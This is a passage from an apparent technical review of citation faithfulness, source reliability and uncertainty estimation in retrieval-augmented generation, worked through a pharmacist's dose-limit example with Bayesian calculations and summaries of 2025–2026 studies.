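The main difficulty is that claims from memory are fairly rare. At the rate for Qwen2.5 7B, 82 of every 1,000 claims come from memory. A detector that caught half of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would raise 41 correct flags and 92 false ones, so only 31% of its flags would be correct. If a false flag is as bad as a missed claim from memory, then to break even the detector would have to be more than 11 times as likely to flag a claim from memory as any other claim (a likelihood ratio above 11).

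A miss may be worse than a false flag, which only makes someone check a sound citation. If a miss is three times as bad, the precision required for flagging to help falls to 25%. With that weighting, flagging reduced the weighted total of misses and false flags by 32% for Qwen2.5 14B, 7% for the 1.5B model and 3% for Llama, but made no difference for the other three. The right value of *c* depends on the reader, and is higher for a pharmacist who won't open the protocol.

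The rule also doesn't account for readers learning to ignore flags. With 8.2% of claims coming from memory, any *c* above about 11 would justify flagging every claim, which would amount to a standing warning.

### Removing a document instead

*Leave-one-out attribution* removes one document at a time and checks whether the output changes. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, built a system that retrieves ten documents, answers the question, and can then answer it ten more times with a different document missing each time. It scores each document's influence from 0 to 1, with 80% of the score based on changes in the answer's words and 20% on changes in its citations. Each document then gets one of four verdicts:

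| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| **Not cited** | Uncited influential | Low influence |

In Faizan and Alharthi's example, a model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly said that both were American and cited the two right documents. ProvenAI labeled one of these "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation", and it labeled seven of the eight remaining documents "uncited influential". Faizan and Alharthi call this mismatch the citation-influence gap.

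The evidence for the gap is thin. The evaluation of 7,405 questions ran without the removals to save computing time, so the gap rests on this one example from a model with 3 billion parameters. The settings capped citations at two, so the model could not have cited the other seven documents. The threshold was at least the median of the ten scores, so a document could score highly and still fall below it. If the average score of 0.97 covers all ten documents, even the "hallucinated" citation must have scored at least 0.65. Removing almost any document changed almost all of the wording, which may reflect how easily a small model rephrases itself more than which documents it relied on.

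Removing a document and changing its contents also test different things. Suppose the protocol, the newsletter and the AI-written summary in the pharmacist's system all give 40 mg. If an auditor removes the protocol, the other two still contain the figure, so the answer stays the same and the protocol looks unused, even if the model had read the figure there. Changing 40 to 30 in all three documents tests whether the model relies on them or on its memory, but an answer of 30 mg doesn't show which document it read. The auditor could put a different false figure in each one, but then the sources would disagree, which the pharmacist's original documents did not.

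Real documents also repeat facts in this way. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 157 facts in long documents and found that 59 had copies elsewhere in the same input, usually on another page. An answer can stay the same when one copy is masked, so a test that masks a single region can miss a real dependence. Abbas and colleagues used leave-one-out scores to distinguish answers drawn from memory from those drawn from context, and the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.67. Removing all the passages together did somewhat better, at 0.62 to 0.75, but that mainly tests whether the model could have answered without them.

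### How a model picks a citation, and what it reports afterwards

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for the process that decides whether to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document containing the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with a document about something else. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts switched the citation on or off.

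The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected. They conclude that citing can run alongside answering as a separate process, which would explain how post-rationalisation happens. But their test was easy. The irrelevant documents concerned other subjects, so matching names was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A more revealing test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital.

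One could ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what determines the reply in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. After a model had answered a question, they replaced or removed the document, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Replacing or removing the document never changed the reply. They then replaced the internal state that the model had built up while processing the question and writing the answer with the state from another run that had the same words but a different document. The reply then always matched the other run.

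So the models base their replies on internal state left over from answering, not on a second look at the document. This is more promising than a guess made afterwards, but the state may record only that a supporting document was present, not that the model used it. When a document said that Paris is the capital of France, the models attributed their answer to the document, although they also answered "Paris" when the document was irrelevant. Afendulev and colleagues leave open which of the two the state reflects, and they do not claim that the replies are accurate in general.

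### Labels written along with the answer

A system can also require the model to state how it is using each source as it writes. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to attach one or more labels to every sentence of its answer. Each label names a document, a sentence in that document, and one of three relations: *quotation*, *compression* (a paraphrase or summary) or *inference*. They first trained the model on annotated examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that resembled reference answers and labels that matched the reference labels.

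The trained model's labels had an F1 score of 51 out of 100, against 43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18 for GPT-5. A label counted only if the document, the sentence and the relation were all correct. Quotation was by far the easiest relation. The trained model scored 65 on quotation, 26 on compression and 29 on inference, while Gemini scored 58, 9 and 1. The comparison favours the trained model because its training used the same dataset and conventions. The scoring also matches each answer to a reference answer sentence by sentence, so a system could lose points for organising a sound answer differently.

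The labels would still help the pharmacist. Software can confirm a quotation by comparing its words with the source, and a reader who sees a sentence marked as an inference knows to check the reasoning as well as the document. The labels resemble the distinction between "attested" and "inferred" that Puren and colleagues want for historians, but they come with training data and a score.

The labels can't show where the claim came from. Wei and colleagues started with finished answers, had GPT-4o propose which source sentences supported them, and had experts check the result. The reference labels therefore describe how an answer's text relates to the text of its sources, and the training rewards a model for reproducing those labels. If the model recalled 40 mg from memory and then found the same words in the protocol, "quotation" would still be the correct label.

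## Combining doubts about sources into a probability

A faithful citation can still point to an unreliable document. Even if the pharmacist's model did read 40 mg in the scan, the scan might be a draft or last year's protocol, or the OCR software might have misread it. Bayes' rule can combine these doubts into one probability that the hospital's protocol sets a limit of 40 mg. The arithmetic is short, but it is hard to find numbers to put into it and to notice when several documents are copies of one.

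### One document

A document multiplies the odds of a claim by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the document's contents are if the claim is true than if it is false. For a document of uncertain origin, the ratio depends on four numbers:

- *a* is the probability that the document is authentic, which here means that the scan is the protocol in force;
- *h* is the probability that an authentic document gives the figure if the claim is true;
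- *f* is the probability that an authentic document gives the figure if the claim is false;
- *g* is the probability that an inauthentic document gives the figure, whether the claim is true or false.

The scan is either authentic or not, so each half of the ratio is a weighted average of the two cases:

LR = [*a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *g*] / [*a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *g*]

The invented values in this example are *a* = 0.9, *h* = 0.98, *f* = 0.01 and *g* = 0.3. The values of *h* and *f* allow for occasional misreadings by the OCR software. If the scan were certainly authentic, the ratio would be 0.98/0.01, or 98. With a 10% chance that it is not authentic, the ratio is 0.912/0.039, or about 23.4.

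Suppose the pharmacist gave the claim a probability of 0.3 before the search, or odds of 0.43 to 1. A ratio of 98 raises the probability to 0.977, and a ratio of 23.4 raises it to 0.909. The doubt about the source roughly quadruples the chance that the claim is false, from 2.3% to 9.1%.

Better OCR would barely help. If an authentic scan always gave the right figure (*h* = 1 and *f* = 0), the ratio would still be only 0.93/0.03, or 31, because an inauthentic scan could give 40 mg when the limit is different. The hospital would gain more by confirming where the scan came from.

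The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann use a model of this kind, in which a source is either perfectly reliable or reports at random. This is the case just described with *h* = 1 and *f* = 0. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) describes this model alongside several competing models.

The model can also revise the probability that a source is authentic based on what the source claims. Suppose the scan gave a limit of 400 mg, which the pharmacist had considered only 1% likely. With the other inputs unchanged, the probability that the scan is authentic falls from 0.9 to 0.37. If two more documents of the same quality independently gave 400 mg, it would rise to 0.96, and the probability that the limit is 400 mg would be 0.99. Bovens and Hartmann similarly argue in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* that reports that fit together increase confidence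 in their content, other things being equal, when the sources are independent and partially reliable.

A single value for *g* is a crude assumption. A forger who wants staff to believe 40 mg will write 40 mg whatever the real limit is, so *g* could be close to 1, which would lower the probability of the claim to about 0.8. But if limits rarely change, last year's protocol probably gives the current figure, so an outdated scan is better evidence than the formula implies. A designer who can distinguish these cases should give each its own numbers.

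### Errors along a chain

Lawyers and psychologists call reasoning through intermediate steps *cascaded inference*. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (Schum and Martin, 1982) starts by separating an event from testimony about it. If a witness says that the defendant was at the scene, the jury must first decide whether the defendant was there and then what that implies about guilt.

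The rarer an event is, therefore, the more reliable a witness must be for their report to be strong evidence. Suppose the defendant is four times as likely to have been present if guilty, and the witness reports seeing the defendant 90% of the time when the defendant was there and 5% of the time when the defendant wasn't. If the chances of presence are 40% for a guilty defendant and 10% for an innocent one, the testimony has a likelihood ratio of 2.9. If they are 4% and 1%, the ratio is only 1.4, because a larger share of the reports are false. An isolated report of an emergency change to a drug limit is weak evidence for the same reason.

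Errors also build up as a statement passes along a chain of people or programs. Suppose each one passes on a limit of 40 correctly 98% of the time, and 1% of the time changes a different limit to 40. After one step, a report of 40 is 98 times as likely if the true limit is 40 as it is if the true limit is something else. That ratio falls to 49 after two steps and 32 after three. It falls mainly because the chance of a false 40 nearly triples over the three steps, while the chance that a true 40 survives drops only from 98% to 94%.

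One unreliable step can limit the strength of the whole chain. If one program passes on a limit of 40 correctly only 90% of the time and changes 20% of other limits to 40, the ratio for the chain cannot exceed 4.5. Schum and Martin found that a weak step has the same effect wherever it occurs, provided that each step depends only on the one before. That condition can fail if, for example, the newsletter's editor and the summarising model both tend towards round numbers. Both steps may then go wrong together, even if each looks sound on its own.

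For hearsay, Schum and Martin also ask whether the original speaker actually said it. A summarising model can likewise attribute a figure to a newsletter that never printed it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The pharmacist has three documents that give 40 mg. If all three were independent and as reliable as the scan, the ratio of 23.4 would apply three times and the probability would be 0.9998. If the newsletter and the summary are pure copies of the protocol, the probability stays at 0.909. The chance of error is then 9 in 100 instead of 2 in 10,000, a much larger difference than any plausible error in the OCR rates would make.

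Most real cases fall in between. Suppose there is a probability *c* that the newsletter's editor simply copied the figure from the scanned document, and otherwise the newsletter is independent and equally good. The newsletter's own likelihood ratio, given what the scan already contains, is then

[*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.912] / [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.039]

This measure of a second document's value is 23.4 if there is no chance of copying. A 20% chance of copying cuts it to 4.0, and a 50% chance cuts it to 1.8. Even a modest suspicion of copying therefore removes most of the value.

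Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the effect for reports that share a source without being exact copies. Each report in their simulation was right 65% of the time. When the correctness of two reports from one source had a correlation of 0.3, a second agreeing report carried about half the weight of an independent one, and a third carried less than a fifth. (Weight here is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that independent reports add up.)

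They then gave language models the same reports. When the prompt stated all the probabilities, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact answer in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports from the same source. Telling the models to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were fully dependent. But it made Opus and Sol less accurate whenever the extra reports contained some new information, so the instruction is safe only when those reports are true copies.

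When the prompt replaced some of the probabilities with verbal descriptions, Opus and Sol came that close to the full-information answer in only 319 and 435 of 998 cases, respectively. They could hardly have done better without the missing numbers. So strong models can do the arithmetic, and the problem for a retrieval system is that nobody supplies the probabilities.

Smaller models may not discount copies even when told that they are copies. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed models false claims about invented people. The 14-billion-parameter phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one news report and 90% after three identical reprints from different outlets. It still accepted 82% when a note said that the reprints were one wire story. The same note cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 76% to zero.

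### Detecting copies from their mistakes

If nobody recorded who copied whom, software can look for shared errors, as historians do with manuscripts. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned that reasoning into a probability. Their method compares two sources over many items and updates the odds that one copied from the other. With the settings they used for real data, each item has one of three effects:

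- a shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2;
- a shared false value multiplies them by about 400;
- a disagreement divides them by 5.

The factor of 400 assumes that there are 100 equally likely wrong values, so two independent sources would seldom make the same mistake. But some mistakes are much more common than others. If half of all independent errors coincided, the factor would be about 8. Errors in two OCR readings of the same smudged typeface could easily coincide that often. Dong and colleagues offer an extension for unequal error rates.

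The method has to identify false values to find the copiers, and vice versa, so Dong and colleagues start with a guess and update it repeatedly. The software estimates the copying between sources, takes a vote on each item that gives probable copiers less weight, and uses the winning values to estimate the copying again. A probable copier keeps some weight because it may have checked or added some values itself.

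They tested the method on author lists for computer science books from 877 online bookstores, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple majority vote was right for 71% of the books. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, and also weighting bookstores by their estimated accuracy raised it to 87%. Weighting by accuracy without discounting copies reached only 79%. A vote among the ten large bookstores that others copied most was right for only 58%.

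Deliberate deception is harder to handle. In a simulation with 25 other sources, 1,000 falsifiers that copied everything from one another could not overturn any true value. Six could overturn one if they copied only half their values and filled in the rest at random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough when they copied 80% of their values and their leader was right about everything else.

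Methods that compare text fail when the text has been reworded. Metales and colleagues built a detector that linked 92% of lightly edited news reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had rewritten. Such a detector would probably miss the pharmacist's AI-written summary too. A hospital could use Dong and colleagues' method instead, but it would have to compare many issues of the newsletter with the protocols those issues describe.

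### The charge of invented precision

The figure 0.909 looks like a measurement, but somebody made up the inputs. Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US standards agency NIST, raise a similar concern about forensic science in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017). They reject the argument that Bayesian reasoning obliges experts to summarise their findings as a likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule is a way for people to update their own probabilities, and a pharmacist may not share the ones a designer chose.

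The inputs are not equally doubtful. A hospital can measure *h* and *f* by checking extracted text against page images. It could estimate *a* by tracing a sample of stored files to the offices that issued them. The hardest to estimate is *g*, since it depends on what a forger or a careless uploader would do. An honest calculation therefore shows how the answer changes with the inputs. This table varies *a* and leaves the rest alone:

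| Probability that the scan is authentic (*a*) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the limit is 40 mg |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.1 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 8.0 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 23.4 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 38.6 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 75.4 | 0.97 |
| 1.00 | 98 | 0.98 |

The pharmacist can use the table to make a decision without knowing the exact value of *a*. If the pharmacist wants to be 99% sure before dispensing, the scan is insufficient even when it is certainly authentic, so it doesn't matter whether *a* is 0.8 or 0.9. A phone call to the drug committee's secretary would raise the probability from 0.909 to 0.996 if it were independent of the scan and equally good evidence.

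There is also some evidence that rough probability estimates are better than none. Schum and Martin had 20 people judge testimony in a criminal case. When people judged each item as a whole, they gave a second witness who repeated the first about as much weight as the first. In 57 of 120 judgments of contradictory testimony, they gave the second witness no weight or treated the contradiction as support. These errors largely disappeared when the same people estimated the component probabilities and the researchers combined them. Breaking up the problem kept people from overlooking its structure, but this doesn't show that their component estimates were accurate.

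**Intervals.** A system could report a range instead of a single number. If *a* is between 0.7 and 0.95, the probability of the claim is between 0.77 and 0.94. If *g* could also be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.9, the range widens to 0.60–0.97. A range shows the uncertainty in the inputs, but when several are uncertain it can become too wide to be useful, and somebody still has to choose the endpoints.

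Ordinal grades such as "strong", "fair" and "weak" avoid the false precision of decimals. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows them from Islamic scholarship on hadith, which grades the people who passed on a report. Its software can upgrade a weak chain of sources when an independent chain agrees with it, but not when the two share an upstream source or rely on the same family of models. It correctly made no upgrades in eight control cases. The test chains were weak only because the researchers had labelled a good source as weak, so the results are little evidence of whether upgraded claims are true.

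Grades don't come with a rule for combining them, so someone must decide how much two "fair" documents count for together. Wu (2026) proposes a compromise in *Split the Labor*. Software assigns the grade from things anyone can observe, such as the document's length and whether the model gave a grounded reason for its reading. The developers then measure how often each grade is right and wrong on cases with known answers, and use those rates as likelihood ratios. The system Wu evaluated used weights set by hand, so the proposal is untested, but it seems the most practical option for a hospital with past cases to learn from.

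Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* develops subjective logic, a system that records how much evidence supports a probability. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and a base rate, which is the probability used when there is no evidence. The expected probability is the belief plus the product of the base rate and the uncertainty.

Suppose the hospital has traced eight files like the scan and found all eight authentic. In the usual version, the belief is 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8, and the uncertainty is 2/(8 + 2), or 0.2. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability is 0.9. If the hospital had instead traced 98 files and found 89 authentic, the expected probability would still be 0.9, but the uncertainty would be only 0.02. Tracing more files could change the first estimate considerably, whereas in the second case the hospital already knows fairly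 well that about one file in ten is not authentic.

*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) sets out subjective logic's rule for second-hand reports, which multiplies the source's belief and disbelief by the trust in the source and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. If the pharmacist trusts the newsletter to degree 0.8 and the newsletter supports 40 mg with belief 0.95 and no disbelief, the pharmacist's belief is 0.76 and the uncertainty is 0.24. Distrust in a source produces uncertainty instead of disbelief, which suits the forged memo because it happens to give the right limit.

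As with likelihood ratios, the designer must still know whether the documents are independent or copy one another before choosing how to combine them. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) explains that cumulative fusion adds up the evidence from different sources, while averaging fusion takes its average. If the AI-written summary repeats the newsletter's opinion exactly, cumulative fusion cuts the uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.14, while averaging fusion leaves it unchanged.

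### When a missing history matters

Information missing from a document's history can also be evidence, and the same ratio measures its strength. The ratio is the probability that the information would be missing if the document were authentic, divided by the probability that it would be missing if the document were inauthentic. If the hospital's software strips the date from every file, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the missing date doesn't change the probability that a file is authentic.

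Suppose that 95% of the hospital's genuine protocols carry a register number, but only 30% of drafts, forgeries and superseded versions do. The likelihood ratio for a missing number is then 0.05/0.70, or about 0.07. A missing number would cut the probability that the scan is authentic from 0.9 to 0.39, and the probability that the limit is 40 mg from 0.909 to 0.57. Finding the number would raise the probability of a 40 mg limit only to 0.95.

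Schum and Martin found that a party's failure to produce evidence at trial can count for as much as testimony. But the reason the evidence is missing matters. A missing signature page is suspicious if the other scans in the series are in order, but ordinary in a document store where the scanner's sheet feeder often drops last pages.

The same logic applies when other documents don't mention a claim. In one of Wu's examples, each source mentions a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, and the claim starts with a probability of 0.2. If two of three sources mention it, the probability rises to 0.39. If two of six do, it falls to about 0.001, because four sources that would probably have mentioned the claim if it were true did not. A system that counts only supporting documents would treat the two cases alike. Silence counts as evidence only when a source had occasion to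 mention the claim.

The rates need to come from the same kind of document as the one being judged. A formal protocol should have a register number, an approval date and a named committee, but even a genuine photograph of a ward noticeboard will have none of these. A designer could take 50 protocols that the pharmacy department has confirmed and count how many lack each item. Drafts, forgeries and outdated copies are harder to collect, but without them the count shows only whether a gap is common among confirmed protocols.

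## What current uncertainty estimates for retrieval systems measure

Many published methods attach an uncertainty score to a RAG system's answer. Developers usually judge these methods by how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so the scores measure claim doubt. Unlike the likelihood-ratio model, none of the methods below has a separate term for the probability that a document is authentic. If one of them put "95% confident" beside "40 mg", the pharmacist would need to know what the number was based on before taking it as reassurance about the scan.

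### Token probabilities and repeated answers

The simplest methods use only the model's own output. A language model gives a probability to each token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. *Predictive entropy* samples several answers to the same prompt and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities:

PE = −(1/B) × Σ ln P(answer | question, passages)

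B is the number of samples. If the samples are "40 mg" and "20 mg", each with a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.69. If every sample is "40 mg" with a probability of 0.98, the score is 0.02.

*Semantic entropy* groups answers that mean the same thing before measuring disagreement, so "40 mg" and "forty milligrams" count as the same answer. A refinement called MARS gives more weight to the words that matter most to the answer. Other measures don't use probabilities and instead compare the sampled answers with one another. The *sum of eigenvalues* roughly counts the different meanings among them, the *degree matrix* measure shows how much they differ on average, and *eccentricity* measures how far they lie from a common centre.

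A forged protocol and a genuine one with the same wording would get the same score from all of these measures. The measures also don't respond reliably to whether a document is relevant. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) tested seven versions of them on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with 3,000 questions from each of three collections. Adding any document lowered the average uncertainty, even when the document was deliberately irrelevant. On one collection, Mistral's sum of eigenvalues fell from 4.18 with no document to 1.08 with either the right document or an irrelevant one.

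### Five axioms for uncertainty after retrieval

Soudani and colleagues set out five axioms for how a good uncertainty measure should change when a model receives retrieved passages. Each axiom compares the model's answer without the passages to its answer with them.

| Axiom | Answer with passages | What the passages do | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Support it | Fall |
| 2 | Same | Contradict it | Rise |
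| 3 | Different | Contradict the old answer and support the new one | Fall |
| 4 | Different | Support the old answer and contradict the new one | Rise |
| 5 | Same | Have no bearing on it | Stay about the same |

All seven measures met axioms 1 and 3 on average. They failed axioms 2 and 4, because average uncertainty fell when it should have risen. Results on axiom 5 varied with the model and the questions.

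The axioms explicitly assume that the passages are factually correct and don't contradict one another. The pharmacist is unsure of both. Suppose the limit is 20 mg and the model would have answered correctly, but a forged scan leads it to answer 40 mg. Axiom 3 then requires the uncertainty to fall, even though the answer has changed from right to wrong.

The correction that Soudani and colleagues propose has the same weakness. It multiplies the original score by a factor, which in their most successful version is

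1.20 − 0.05 × *same* − 0.05 × *old support* − 0.90 × *new support*

Each term runs from 0 to 1. *Same* is how likely the two answers are to mean the same thing. The other two terms are how well the passages support the answer given without them and the final answer, given with them. Support for the final answer has nearly all the weight. In the forgery example, the passages fully support 40 mg and the other two terms are zero, so the factor is 0.30 and the correction would cut the wrong answer's uncertainty by 70%.

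The correction helps when the passages are sound. For Llama 2, it raised the AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, by 0.03 to 0.10 for each of four measures on each of three collections. Semantic entropy, for example, went from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects. But even after the correction, uncertainty rose as axiom 2 requires in only 22% to 50% of the relevant cases. Both models are old, so these numbers may not hold for current ones.

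### Separating supported claims from the rest

A claim can be true without support from the passages, and false despite it. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore estimate the two cases separately. Their method, FRANQ, computes

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + [1 − P(faithful)] × P(true | unfaithful)

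In this usage, a claim is faithful if the passages imply it, whether or not the model used them. "Faithful" therefore means the same thing as "supported" does for a citation.

For a long answer, FRANQ first splits the text into separate claims. A small model called AlignScore then estimates how likely it is that the passages imply each claim. The estimate for faithful claims starts from the probability that the language model gives to the claim's words with the passages in the prompt, and the estimate for unfaithful claims starts from the probability of the same words without the passages. For short answers, FRANQ uses semantic entropy and the sum of eigenvalues instead of these probabilities.

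Fadeeva and colleagues convert these raw scores into probabilities of truth by calibrating them on labelled examples. If 80% of the claims with a certain score turned out to be true, that score becomes 0.8. In the main version, they fit one conversion to faithful claims and another to unfaithful ones. A claim with a 0.9 chance of being faithful, a 0.95 chance of being true if faithful and a 0.4 chance of being true if unfaithful would score 0.895 (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4).

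If an answer repeats "40 mg" from a forged protocol, P(faithful) is close to 1, and the resulting estimate depends almost entirely on how confidently the model reads the text. Document quality affects the estimate only through the labelled examples used for calibration. If one supported claim in ten was false in those examples because its document was wrong, calibration would reflect that error rate only as an average across all documents, so it could not single out the scan with the missing page. The passages in the long-answer tests came from Wikipedia, so a hospital would need to label its own examples. This is feasible, because performance levelled off at about 120 examples for short answers and 300 for long ones.

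FRANQ's improvement over simpler methods was modest. Fadeeva and colleagues scored each method by PR-AUC, which is higher when a method finds more false claims and flags fewer true ones. On short answers, averaged over four sets of questions, the main version of FRANQ came first for all four models. Its lead over the best method outside the FRANQ family ranged from 0.002 to 0.022, and the smallest lead is well within the margin of error. On long answers, it came first for two of the four models. For Llama 8B, it scored 0.081, below the 0.102 scored by a basic measure of token uncertainty.

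One experiment comes closer to the pharmacist's problem. GPT-4o rewrote half of the retrieved passages to include plausible errors, such as a changed date or place, and Llama 3B answered from the result. FRANQ scored 0.813, level with a standard classifier trained on the same three inputs. But for this test, Fadeeva and colleagues replaced FRANQ's estimate for faithful claims with the probability that the model gives to the claim *without* the passages, because this worked best when documents were wrong. That probability alone scored 0.801, so most of FRANQ's performance came from comparing the answer with what the model had learned in training.

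This can work for trivia that a model learned in training. But a model won't have learned a hospital's own dose limit unless the limit matches published references, and it would then treat a genuine change to the protocol as doubtful. The designer also has to suspect the documents beforehand to know which version of FRANQ to use.

### Predicting which passages help

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, score the passages before the model answers. They trained a small model to predict a passage's *utility*, meaning how well a particular language model would answer the question if it received only that passage. For the training examples, they ran the language model on one passage at a time and computed

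utility = (*accuracy* + *entailment*) / 2

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Entailment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the passage supports the answer. Asked who sang a duet with Reba McEntire, Gemma 2 9B correctly answered Linda Davis from a passage about the song, but gave wrong names from two passages about an album of McEntire's duets. The predictor ranked both album passages below the one about the song.

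The method measures confidence by the highest predicted utility among the passages retrieved for a question. On six question sets, it matched or beat methods that sample many answers, with much less computation. It did especially well on complex questions and those about rare or non-existent subjects.

The training formula gives 0.5 both to a passage that fully supports a wrong answer and to one that contains no support but happens to prompt the model to recall the right answer from memory. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata add a second training objective based on accuracy alone, which should help distinguish the two cases. Neither objective depends on who wrote the passage. The forged memo that correctly says 40 mg would get the maximum score, since the answer is right and the memo supports it.

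Taking the maximum also means that if one passage looks very useful and four others contradict it, the score is as high as if all five agreed. The pharmacist would learn that the store contains a passage the model can answer from, but not that it also contains an official notice with a different figure.

### Trying a different search

In an agentic system, an early search that returns the wrong documents can send all the later steps astray. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, measure how easily this happens with a method called R²C. The system first answers the question normally. R²C then picks a point in that process, changes something, and lets the system continue to a new answer. It uses three kinds of change:

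- It rewords a search query, which may bring back different documents.
- It tells the model to treat the documents found so far as unhelpful and to search again.
- It has the model summarise its documents and check whether the final answer is correct and supported, and resume searching if not.

The confidence score is the share of these runs that end with the original answer. If eight out of ten gave 40 mg again, the score would be 0.8.

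Soudani and colleagues tested R²C on five agentic systems, with 500 questions from each of three collections. Its average AUROC was 0.82, against 0.77 for the best alternative, which asks the model whether its answer is true. R²C retrieved about 25 different documents per question, while a method that simply reruns the whole process retrieved about 15. With about three runs, R²C matched the other methods' performance with ten.

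Of these methods, this one is closest to the administrative judge's duty to look for evidence on both sides. A reworded query might turn up the notice that lowers the limit to 20 mg, and the confidence score would fall if the notice changed the answer. But R²C gives the instruction to treat documents as unhelpful at random, whether they are good or bad, so the instruction is not a judgment about them. The experiments used a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018, so they don't test the method on planted pages or on old and new versions of the same protocol.

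### Whether the passages are enough

A passage can be relevant and accurate without settling the question. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) classifies a proposed answer by whether the passages support it, refute it, or are insufficient to decide. If a protocol sets one limit for patients with kidney disease and another for everyone else, a passage stating both limits is insufficient until a second passage shows whether the patient has kidney disease.

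In SURE-RAG, a small model compares the answer with each passage and estimates the probability that the passage supports the answer, refutes it or does neither. SURE-RAG combines these probabilities into features of the whole set of passages, such as the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the amount of disagreement. A simple classifier uses these features to assign the answer a class. The system answers only if the class is "supported" and its probability, minus a penalty for uncertainty, exceeds a threshold.

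Qiu and colleagues built 4,026 test cases from questions that need at least two facts. They removed a necessary passage, substituted irrelevant ones, or altered the answer so that the passages refuted it. SURE-RAG's F1 score, averaged over the three classes, was 0.91. Averaging the passages' individual scores gave an F1 of only 0.65, which shows that judging the passages together helps. A less transparent model that also read all the passages together scored 0.89.

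The artificial cases made the task easier. SURE-RAG benefited from retrieval scores left over from their construction, and without those scores one version fell from 0.90 to 0.84. On HaluBench, a separate collection of more natural answers, SURE-RAG was much worse than GPT-4o at finding unsafe answers, with an F1 of 0.33 against 0.74. Even when SURE-RAG answered only the 30% of test cases it was most confident about, 16% of those answers lacked sufficient support.

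SURE-RAG could in principle express doubt about a source if the claim it checked covered the source's status, such as whether a protocol is in force. The scan alone is enough to support "the scan gives 40 mg", but "the protocol in force gives 40 mg" also requires something like an entry in the hospital's register. Without that entry, the system should return "insufficient". Qiu and colleagues tested only short answers treated as single claims, so it is unknown how well SURE-RAG would handle claims about a source's status.

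### Rating sources by their agreement

Two other methods deal with the sources more directly. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces RA-RAG, which rates sources by comparing their answers with one another, so no one has to supply the correct answers. It takes a vote among the sources on each of many questions, then rates each source by how well it agrees with the winning answers. It repeats these steps, giving highly rated sources more weight in each new vote. When a user asks a new question, the system takes a weighted vote among a few reliable sources.

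The procedure is sensible if sources make their mistakes independently, and Hwang and colleagues tested it on sources they had generated to do so. But when some sources copy others, the less accurate ones can get the higher ratings. Suppose one of five sources is a newsletter that is right about 70% of questions, two others copy everything from it, and the remaining two are independent and each right 90% of the time. The newsletter and its copies always have the majority. If no wrong answers match except the copied ones, the cross-check rates these three at 100% and the two better sources at 63%, the share of questions on which each of them and the newsletter are both right. Further rounds reinforce the error. Discounting probable copies first, as Dong and colleagues do for bookstores, would address this.

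A rating for a whole source also can't reveal a forged document filed under that source's name. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this risk, in which someone hacks a reliable source's account. The forgery would then receive the real owner's good rating.

### Measuring conflict between passages

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) measures disagreement among the passages retrieved for one question. A small language model reads each passage and judges how much evidence the passage gives for each candidate answer. As in subjective logic, the method converts this evidence into belief in particular answers and remaining uncertainty. It then combines the passages one at a time. When two passages support different answers, the method turns 60% of the conflict between them into uncertainty. The system answers directly if the final uncertainty is below 0.35, explains that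 the sources disagree if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to give a definite answer if it is higher.

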